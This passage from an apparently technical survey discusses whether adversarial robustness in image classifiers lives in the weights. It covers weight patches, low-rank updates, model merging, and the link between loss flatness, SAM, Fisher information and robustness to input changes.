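The patched network is $\theta_{\text{std}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{RWS}_c$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the patch. For example, if $v_{\text{base}}=(2,0)$ and $v_c=(1.5,1)$, the signature is $(0,1)$, and at full strength the patched network differs from the starting point by $(2,1)$. Cai and colleagues found that simply subtracting the standard weights from the robust ones did not give useful signatures, especially when they tried to combine several.

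The table gives the average accuracy on corrupted images.

| Network and data | Standard network | With the matching patch | Separate network for each corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 65.44% | 84.76% | 88.97% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 36.76% | 58.62% | 64.72% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 23.58% | 44.25% | 51.55% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 29.65% | 52.81% | 55.97% |

These figures assume that someone knows which corruption affects each image and applies the right patch. The patches also worked at partial strength. An $\alpha$ of 0.6 was best for moderate corruption of CIFAR-10 images, while the most severe corruption needed 0.9 or 1.

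The patches contain only the first five layers. In the VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, including the later layers of the signature as well lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 75.35%.

A signature from one dataset also helps a network trained on another. Signatures from CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 18.89 points, compared with 21.86 for CIFAR-100's own signatures. On corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images, they raised accuracy by 8.65 points, compared with 20.67 for Tiny-ImageNet's own. Signatures from Tiny-ImageNet raised the accuracy of a full ImageNet network from 11.14% to 17.53%, while training on corrupted ImageNet images with the same amount of computation reached 14.52%. For a given corruption, the cosine similarity between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 signatures was above 0.5, and in some cases it reached 0.8.

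This is good evidence that resistance to blur or fog is partly a separate component of the weights. The evidence doesn't extend to adversarial examples, because fog is the same for every network, while an attacker looks for whatever weakness the patched network still has. A patch that removed nine out of ten weaknesses might help a lot in fog but hardly at all against PGD.

The method also needs a common starting point, because separately trained networks may store the same pattern in different neurons. Cai and colleagues found that even the same random starting weights were not enough, so they started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

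### What purification predicts for a patch

The same subtraction would work very well in Allen-Zhu and Li's model. We can write the weights of one neuron in the running example as a pair, with the amount of its own pattern first and the amount of the dense mixture second. Clean training gives $(1,\,0.145)$ and adversarial training, at its best, gives $(1,\,0)$. If the starting weights are close to zero, the signature is $(0.021,\,-0.142)$ and the patched neuron is $(1.021,\,0.003)$, so the patch removes almost all of the mixture.

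The mixture is also the same for every neuron, so a patch from one network should work on another trained for the same task, even if the two networks' neurons detect the patterns in a different order. In Li and Li's patch model, though, adversarial training adds a different robust feature for each class, so the patch would help only if the neurons for each class matched. If a signature made from adversarially trained networks worked across random starts with no loss of clean accuracy, that would be strong evidence for purification. The corruption signatures, however, fail without a shared pre-trained start.

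### Updates in a few shared directions

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large network cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only an addition to it:

$$W'=W+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=BA$$

If $W$ is $d$ by $d$, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $d$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 16, the update has 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. Each row of $\Delta W$ is the change to one neuron's weight vector and is a combination of the same $r$ rows of $A$, so a low-rank update moves all the neurons' weight vectors in a layer along a few shared directions.

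Allen-Zhu and Li added experiments to the fourth version of *Feature Purification* which show that adversarial training can work through low-rank updates. Their theory leads one to expect this. If every neuron contains the same mixture, removing it changes the weight matrix by

$$\Delta W\approx-\frac{k}{d}\,\mathbf{1}\,(Mw^\star)^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This matrix has rank one, however many neurons there are.

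But the patch model also allows a low-rank update. In that model, each neuron's weights change only along the robust feature and the fragile feature of its class, so the update for ten classes has a rank of at most 20. Low-rank updates are evidence against explanations in which adversarial training has to change each neuron in its own way, but they don't distinguish cleaning from replacement. They also aren't specific to robustness, since people use LoRA for many kinds of fine-tuning.

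More recent work uses low-rank updates mainly to save computation. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) adversarially trains such updates for models like CLIP, which match pictures with text, using only a few examples. *Elytra* (2025) trains a rank-16 update on adversarial images labelled with their true classes, and adds it to a fine-tuned vision transformer as a "security patch". The original weights stay frozen, so the owner can remove the patch.

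*A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses a different problem, adversarial images that disrupt the fine-tuning of an image generator. Its method trains two low-rank additions, one for defence, and learns how to balance them.

Training a patch like *Elytra*'s on one network and adding it to another would be a better test of transfer. A patch that works on the network it was trained on shows only that a small change to the weights is enough to make that network more robust.

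### Merging networks

Merging combines several networks with the same architecture into one. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) gives the two simplest recipes. One is to average the weights. The other, task arithmetic, starts from the weights $W_{\text{PT}}$ of a shared pre-trained network and adds a fraction of each network's change:

$$W=W_{\text{PT}}+\sum_t\lambda_t\,\Delta W_t$$

Every $\lambda_t$ is commonly set to 0.4, so a robust network would contribute only 40% of what it had learned. It need not lose most of its robustness as a result. In the purification example, averaging a clean-trained network with its adversarially trained copy would halve the mixture. An attack through the mixture would then have to be twice as long, about 0.095 instead of 0.048, which is more than the 0.083 that even pure neurons can withstand. If real networks worked this way, the averaged network should be nearly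 as robust as the adversarially trained one.

*Mixup Model Merge* (2025) tested merged language models on prompts with misspelled words. On SST2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, the misspellings lowered the score of a merged instruction-following and mathematics model from 92.78% to 90.37%. On CoLA, a test of grammar, they lowered the score of a merged mathematics and coding model from 72.87% to 31.35%. Choosing the proportions of the second merger at random, as the paper proposes, raised its SST2 score without misspellings from 57.68% to 78.21%, but its score with them fell from 50.92% to 49.20%. Robustness to misspelling evidently varies a lot between mergers, and improving a merged model's accuracy on normal prompts does not necessarily make it more robust. The mergers were meant to combine skills, so these results do not show whether adversarial training in one parent protects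 the merged model.

Weaknesses can be transferred between networks through their weights. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training so that a particular trigger in the input produces the attacker's answer. In *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a backdoor worked on 99.96% of attempts on its target task after models were merged by task arithmetic. Ordinary adversarial weaknesses are not planted deliberately, and they may be spread through the network in a way that merging affects quite differently.

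### Copying activations instead of weights

Shafahi and colleagues also tried a method that lets all the weights change. Starting from a robust CIFAR-100 network, they trained every layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty for moving the activations $z$ away from those of the original network, $z_0$:

$$L+\lambda\,\|z(x)-z_0(x)\|_2$$

With almost no penalty, the network reached 89.07% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.61%. With $\lambda=0.005$, it had 79.35% clean and 17.61% robust accuracy. Freezing the layers had given about the same robust accuracy, 17.70%, but lower clean accuracy, 72.05%. So the weights can change with almost no loss of robustness, as long as the network still responds to clean images much as the robust one did.

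This method still begins with robust weights. Ilyas and colleagues instead used only images, training a network with new random weights on their robust dataset. This seems to transfer much less robustness. At the 8/255 limit, Xing and colleagues measured 42.9% with frozen layers, while Crawford and colleagues found only 2.0% after training on rebuilt images. The comparison is a little unfair because freezing layers keeps almost the entire trained network, whereas a network trained on the images starts from scratch.

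### Why one route does not rule out the other

Successful transfer through frozen layers proves that those layers compute something robust that is useful beyond their original task. It cannot show whether fragility comes from the data or the weights, because transferring the layers also transfers the input features they use. A weight difference that made other networks robust would prove more, because it would show that robustness is a separable component of what a network has learned. Transfer through images would prove that clean training can find robust weights when the data favour them.

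A classifier's robustness can be in its weights whether they were copied from another classifier or learned from altered data. In the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training changed the weights on the two measurements from 1 and 10 to 0.84 and 0.73. Copying those two weights into another classifier makes it robust too. Ordinary training gives the same weights if noise is first added to the training data, raising the standard deviation of the first measurement from 1 to 1.09 and that of the second from 0.1 to 0.37.

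A failed transfer isn't decisive either. Adding weights can fail merely because the two networks arrange their neurons differently, and rebuilt images can fail because they don't look enough like photographs.

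## Does robustness to changed inputs go with robustness to changed weights?

"Robust weights" could mean weights that can be disturbed without harming the network. Researchers usually call this property flatness, meaning that the loss barely rises when the trained weights change slightly. If flat networks also withstood changed inputs, it might be possible to defend a network by making it flatter, without training it on any attacked images.

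### Turning an input change into a weight change

At the first layer, the two kinds of change are interchangeable for any single image. The layer turns an image $x$ into $Wx$. If an attacker adds $d$ to the image, the layer outputs $Wx+Wd$. Someone who leaves the image alone can get the same output by adding

$$\Delta W=\frac{(Wd)\,x^\top}{|x|^2}$$

to the weights, because $x^\top x=|x|^2$. This weight change has size $|Wd|/|x|$ (the root of the sum of its squared entries), and no smaller one has the same effect on the image.

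Suppose the image has length 20, a plausible figure for 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and the attack moves the layer's output by 1. The matching weight change has size 0.05. If the layer has 64 neurons like the earlier one, each with 3,072 weights of size 0.02, that change is about 0.6% of the length of the layer's full weight vector.

So if the network classifies this image correctly under every first-layer weight change of size up to 0.05, it also withstands every attack that moves the first layer's output by up to 1. The reverse does not hold, because a weight change can move the layer's output in any direction, while an input change can only move it by a vector of the form $Wd$. The identity assumes that every weight can change freely. In a convolutional layer, each filter applies at every position, so changing the filter usually cannot reproduce an attack exactly.

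### One weight change has to serve every image

The guarantee requires tolerance on each image separately, but flatness usually concerns the average loss over many images. An attacker chooses a new $d$ for each image. A weight change is the same for all of them, and the one above affects another image $x'$ by

$$\Delta W\,x'=\frac{x\cdot x'}{|x|^2}\,Wd$$

If the two images are perpendicular, the effect is zero. A weight change that spoils the prediction for one image in a hundred barely changes the average loss, so that average can look flat even if every image has its own weight change that would spoil its prediction. Reproducing separate attacks on 100 perpendicular images at once takes a weight change of size 0.5, instead of 0.05 for one image. With more images than input values, no single change to $W$ can, in general, reproduce all the attacks.

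The exception is an attack that adds the same pattern $d$ to every image, which has the same effect as adding $Wd$ to the layer's constants.

### Flatness and adversarial training

Adversarial training tends to overfit. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43% on test images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, reduced this gap by attacking the weights as well as the images:

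$$\min_w\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(w+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|\ \text{ in each layer } l$$

Each image has its own change $\delta_i$, while all the images in a batch share the weight change $v$. With $\gamma=0.005$, a typical setting, $v$ can be up to half a percent as long as the layer's weights. At each step, the method attacks the images, moves the weights by $v$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the training update at the moved weights, and then removes $v$. This adds about 8% to the training time.

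The table gives robust accuracy at the best point in training and at the end.

| Data and attack | Adversarial training, best | Adversarial training, end | With weight changes, best | With weight changes, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), $\ell_\infty$ | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |

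The direction of the weight change matters. Random weight changes had to be about 200 times larger than adversarial ones to flatten the loss as much, and changes that large made the network hard to train.

Networks with a flatter loss were not always more robust. Of the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, stopping training early gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had not yet learned to resist attacks on its training images. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.02 flattened the loss further and made the network less robust.

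In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured the flatness of many adversarially trained networks by how much the loss on attacked images rose when the weights changed. They used random changes up to half as long as each layer's weights, and worst-case changes, which they searched for with PGD on each batch, at most 0.075% as long. The table covers some of their CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 limit, trained without early stopping.

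| Version of adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Loss rise, random changes | Loss rise, worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Adversarial weight changes | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment, which alters images more heavily | 46.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

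Across all their networks, the loss on attacked images had a correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss under random weight changes and 0.54 with the rise under worst-case weight changes. But the network that was flattest under random changes, Entropy-SGD, was almost 10 points less robust than the one trained with extra images. Much of the benefit also seems to come from avoiding overfitting. With early stopping, standard adversarial training reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 46.4% for adversarial weight changes and 43.1% for Entropy-SGD.

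The last column shows that these networks are not literally robust to weight changes. A well-chosen change of less than a thousandth raised the standard network's loss by 6.48, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. So a network can be substantially robust to input changes but have almost no robustness to worst-case weight changes.

Stutz and colleagues measured the loss on attacked images because they did not expect flatness of the clean loss to track robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li's model shows why. Adding the dense mixture to pure neurons hardly changes the output on clean images, so the clean loss is nearly flat in this direction. But smaller attacks then fool the network, so the loss on attacked images can rise steeply.

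### Training against weight changes alone

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains on unchanged images and attacks only the weights:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v,\,x,\,y)\Big]$$

Sharpness-aware minimization was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also makes networks robust to input changes. In the layer described above, an input change adds $Wd$ to the output and a weight change adds $\Delta W\,x$. They reasoned that if the later layers tolerate one disturbance, they may tolerate the other.

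The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ limit of 32/255, or 0.125, a quarter of the usual limit.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.7% | 94.5% |
| SAM with small weight changes ($\rho=0.1$) | 43.6% | 95.4% |
| SAM with larger weight changes ($\rho=0.4$) | 51.8% | 94.7% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | 79.5% | 84.5% |
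| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ limit 0.5 | 84.8% | 89.2% |

SAM therefore gives some robustness without lowering clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training lowers it. But this robustness is to very weak attacks, and even very mild adversarial training protects against them much better. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with a limit of only 16/255 gave 57.9% robust accuracy and 74.3% clean accuracy. SAM's best figures were 30.1% and 77.8%, and ordinary training's were 11.4% and 76.5%.

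The benefit also depends on the network. The setting that added 11.9 points in the table added 2.4 points for a wider ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. In a film-review classifier, SAM lowered the success rates of two word-changing attacks, one from 22.7% to 17.1% and the other from 84.1% to 74.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier on data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong measurement and many weak ones. They compare the weight on the strong measurement with the total weight on the weak ones. For the earlier example with 400 weak measurements, clean training gives a ratio of 0.037. Their formulas multiply this ratio by

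$$\frac{\eta}{\eta-\varepsilon}\ \text{ for adversarial training,}\qquad 1+\tfrac23\varepsilon^2\ \text{ for SAM,}$$

where $\eta=0.1$ is the mean of a weak measurement and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change. At a limit of 0.05, adversarial training doubles the ratio, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. Both methods favour the strong measurement, but SAM does so far more weakly. The two limits are in different units, however, since one applies to measurements and the other to weights, so equal values of $\varepsilon$ are not equally severe.

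### What makes a network sensitive to each kind of change

A single neuron's sensitivity to input changes depends on the size of its weights, while its sensitivity to weight changes depends on the size of its inputs. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$ can move the weighted sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and changing every weight by $\varepsilon$ can move it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|x_i|$. For the neuron with 3,072 weights of 0.02, an input change of 8/255 can move the sum by 1.9. Changing every weight by 0.001 can move it by 1.5 if the image's average value is 0.5. Halving the weights would halve the first figure but not change the second.

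The two kinds of disturbance then pass through the same later layers. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the effect of changing every weight in one layer by up to $\varepsilon$. The difference between the scores for classes $i$ and $j$ changes by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|z\|_1\;\Big(\prod_{k}\|W^k\|\Big)\;\|w_i-w_j\|_1$$

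Here $z$ is the layer's input, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes, and the product covers the layers in between. $\|W^k\|$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any neuron of each such layer. The bound for an $\ell_\infty$ attack on the image has the same form, with the corresponding sum for the first layer in place of $\|z\|_1$. Smaller weights in the later layers tighten both bounds, which is one reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to go together.

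The distance between the top two class scores, the margin, also protects against both. A theorem in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) treats it as a shared budget. Leaving out some conditions on sparsity, a prediction on a training image survives an input change of size $\nu$ together with a weight change of size

$$r=\frac{\text{margin}-\zeta\nu}{2\,l}$$

where $\zeta$ and $l$ measure the sensitivity to inputs and to weights. With a margin of 10, $\zeta=4$ and $l=3$, the network can withstand a weight change of 1.67 on an unchanged image, but only 1 if the attacker also changes the image by 1.

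Tsai and colleagues trained networks with penalties based on their bound and attacked the weights with PGD. When each weight could change by 0.005, a small digit classifier trained in the ordinary way had 19.0% accuracy, while their version had 50.2%. On CIFAR-10, changes of 0.001 reduced a small ordinary network's accuracy from 58.7% to 13.1%. One of their penalised networks fell only from 42.7% to 38.7%, but its accuracy before the attack was 16 points lower than the ordinary network's. When each weight was rounded to two bits, the penalised digit classifier lost 28.7 points of accuracy and the ordinary one lost 85.1.

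Directly training the digit classifier on attacked weights failed, with accuracies between 10% and 14%. SAM works on a similar principle, so the size of the changes may explain the failure. A limit of 0.01 on each of this network's roughly 111,000 weights allows a total change of length 3.3. Zhang and colleagues used lengths of at most 0.5 in networks with far more weights.

In each layer of the penalised digit classifier, the weights cluster more tightly around zero than in the ordinary classifier. This narrower distribution comes from training against weight changes, so it is not evidence about adversarial training on images. The tests also did not include attacks on images.

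### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how quickly a network's predicted probabilities change when its weights or input change slightly. For a small weight change $v$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac12 v^\top F_w v$, where $F_w$ is the Fisher information matrix of the weights. A low value means that noise in the weights has little effect on the predictions. A second matrix, $F_x$, measures sensitivity to input changes in the same way.

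For a single neuron that gives one of two classes the probability $p$, the matrices are

$$F_w=p(1-p)\,x x^\top,\qquad F_x=p(1-p)\,w w^\top$$

Again, the sensitivity to the weights depends on the inputs, and the sensitivity to the inputs depends on the weights. Both sensitivities include the factor $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ to about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) show in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* that adversarial training with a small $\ell_2$ limit $\varepsilon$ in effect penalises $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the input matrix. They apply this result to the activations before the last layer, which implies that adversarial training reduces the information they carry about the image. Random noise of the same length penalises only the average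 eigenvalue, so it has little effect on the worst directions.

They also measured the weights of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The stronger the attack in training, the lower the Fisher information of the weights about the task. This is the most direct evidence that training against input changes also makes networks more tolerant of weight changes. The evidence concerns very small weight changes, so it does not conflict with the large losses that Stutz and colleagues found by searching for the worst weight change.

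Their formula connecting the two quantities works mainly in one direction. Lowering the information in the weights lowers the effective information that the activations carry about the image. But a network can also lower that effective information by making its activations less sensitive to pixels, without becoming more tolerant of changes to its weights. Adversarial training reduced the total length of the weights only when the $\ell_2$ limit was above 1, which is twice the usual value, so smaller weights do not generally explain the measured result.

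A network with low Fisher information can still retain much of the image, since Terzi and colleagues could largely rebuild images from a robust network's activations. They also found that a new last layer trained on robust features did better than one trained on ordinary features when the new task was unlike the original, and worse when it was similar. When transferred from CIFAR-100 to photographs of house numbers, the robust network had 70.6% clean accuracy and the ordinary one 55.6%. When transferred to CIFAR-10, the robust network had 74.5% and the ordinary one 80.2%. Task similarity may therefore explain some of the conflicting results on clean accuracy in transfer learning.

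### Flat regions where the network is wrong

A confident network has a flat loss even when it is confidently wrong. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that flatness gives robustness close to an image but not further away. They study relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the weights so that rescaling a layer does not change it. For the last layer, with class weights $W$, activations $h$ and predicted probabilities $p$, it is at most

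$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big)$$

A low value means a flat loss. The last factor is 0.5 if the network gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, and 0.002 if it gives one of them 0.999. The true label does not appear in the formula, so the value is equally low when the confident answer is wrong.

Walter and colleagues report that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions of this kind. An attack on a correctly classified image crosses a steep region and ends in another flat region. They argue that robustness beyond the immediate neighbourhood requires the loss to curve sharply away from the data. Their earlier study, *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), noted that input changes relate non-linearly to weight changes. The exact match at the first layer holds for one chosen change, and it does not make the loss behave the same way along both paths.

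Walter and colleagues used flatness to derive a local certificate, a distance within which the loss cannot rise by more than a set amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the certificate can fail because it ignores the slope of each example's loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum of the average loss, only the average slope has to be zero.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, $x=1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. At that point, the loss gradient with respect to the weights is twice as large for the label-0 example as for each label-1 example, and it has the opposite sign. The gradients therefore average to zero, although none of them is zero. This is again a difference between a single example and the average, here in the slope of the loss. Moving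 the input of a label-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, over 210 times the certificate's figure of 0.000011.

The error matters in trained networks too. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, Opazo changed the activations before the last layer by up to 0.3% of their length, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In all 10,240 network-image pairs, the loss rose by more than the curvature term allowed. Opazo's corrected bound, which keeps the slope, held in every test, but it applies only to changes in the activations. A guarantee for pixels would also require a limit on how far an attacker can move those activations.

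### How far can the two separate?

In principle, the two kinds of robustness can be almost unrelated. Multiplying a two-class network's final scores by 10 changes neither its decisions nor its adversarial examples. But for a correctly classified image with a margin of 5, the loss falls from 0.0067 to about $2\times10^{-22}$, and its slope and curvature at the trained weights nearly vanish. By these local measures the clean loss is now extremely flat, although the network is no more robust. SAM is harder to satisfy this way because it tests weight changes of a definite size, and a change that flips the answer would now produce a very large loss.

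The opposite case is a network that withstands changed inputs but depends on precise weights. For example, a network could take an input $x$ that is either 1 or $-1$, compute $100x-99x$ through two separate neurons, and answer with the sign. An attacker has to move the input by more than 1 to change the answer. But lowering the first weight by 1% and raising the second by 1% gives $99x-99.99x=-0.99x$, which has the wrong sign for both inputs.

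Real networks fall between these extremes. Their margins and later layers affect both kinds of robustness, which probably explains why SAM helps a little against attacked images and why adversarial training lowers the Fisher information of the weights. But the flatness of the loss on clean images is a poor test of whether weights are free of dense mixtures, since adding a dense mixture barely changes that loss. A better test would move the weights of an adversarially trained network back towards their clean-trained values and measure the loss on both clean and attacked images. If purification explains the network's robustness, only the loss on attacked images should rise much.
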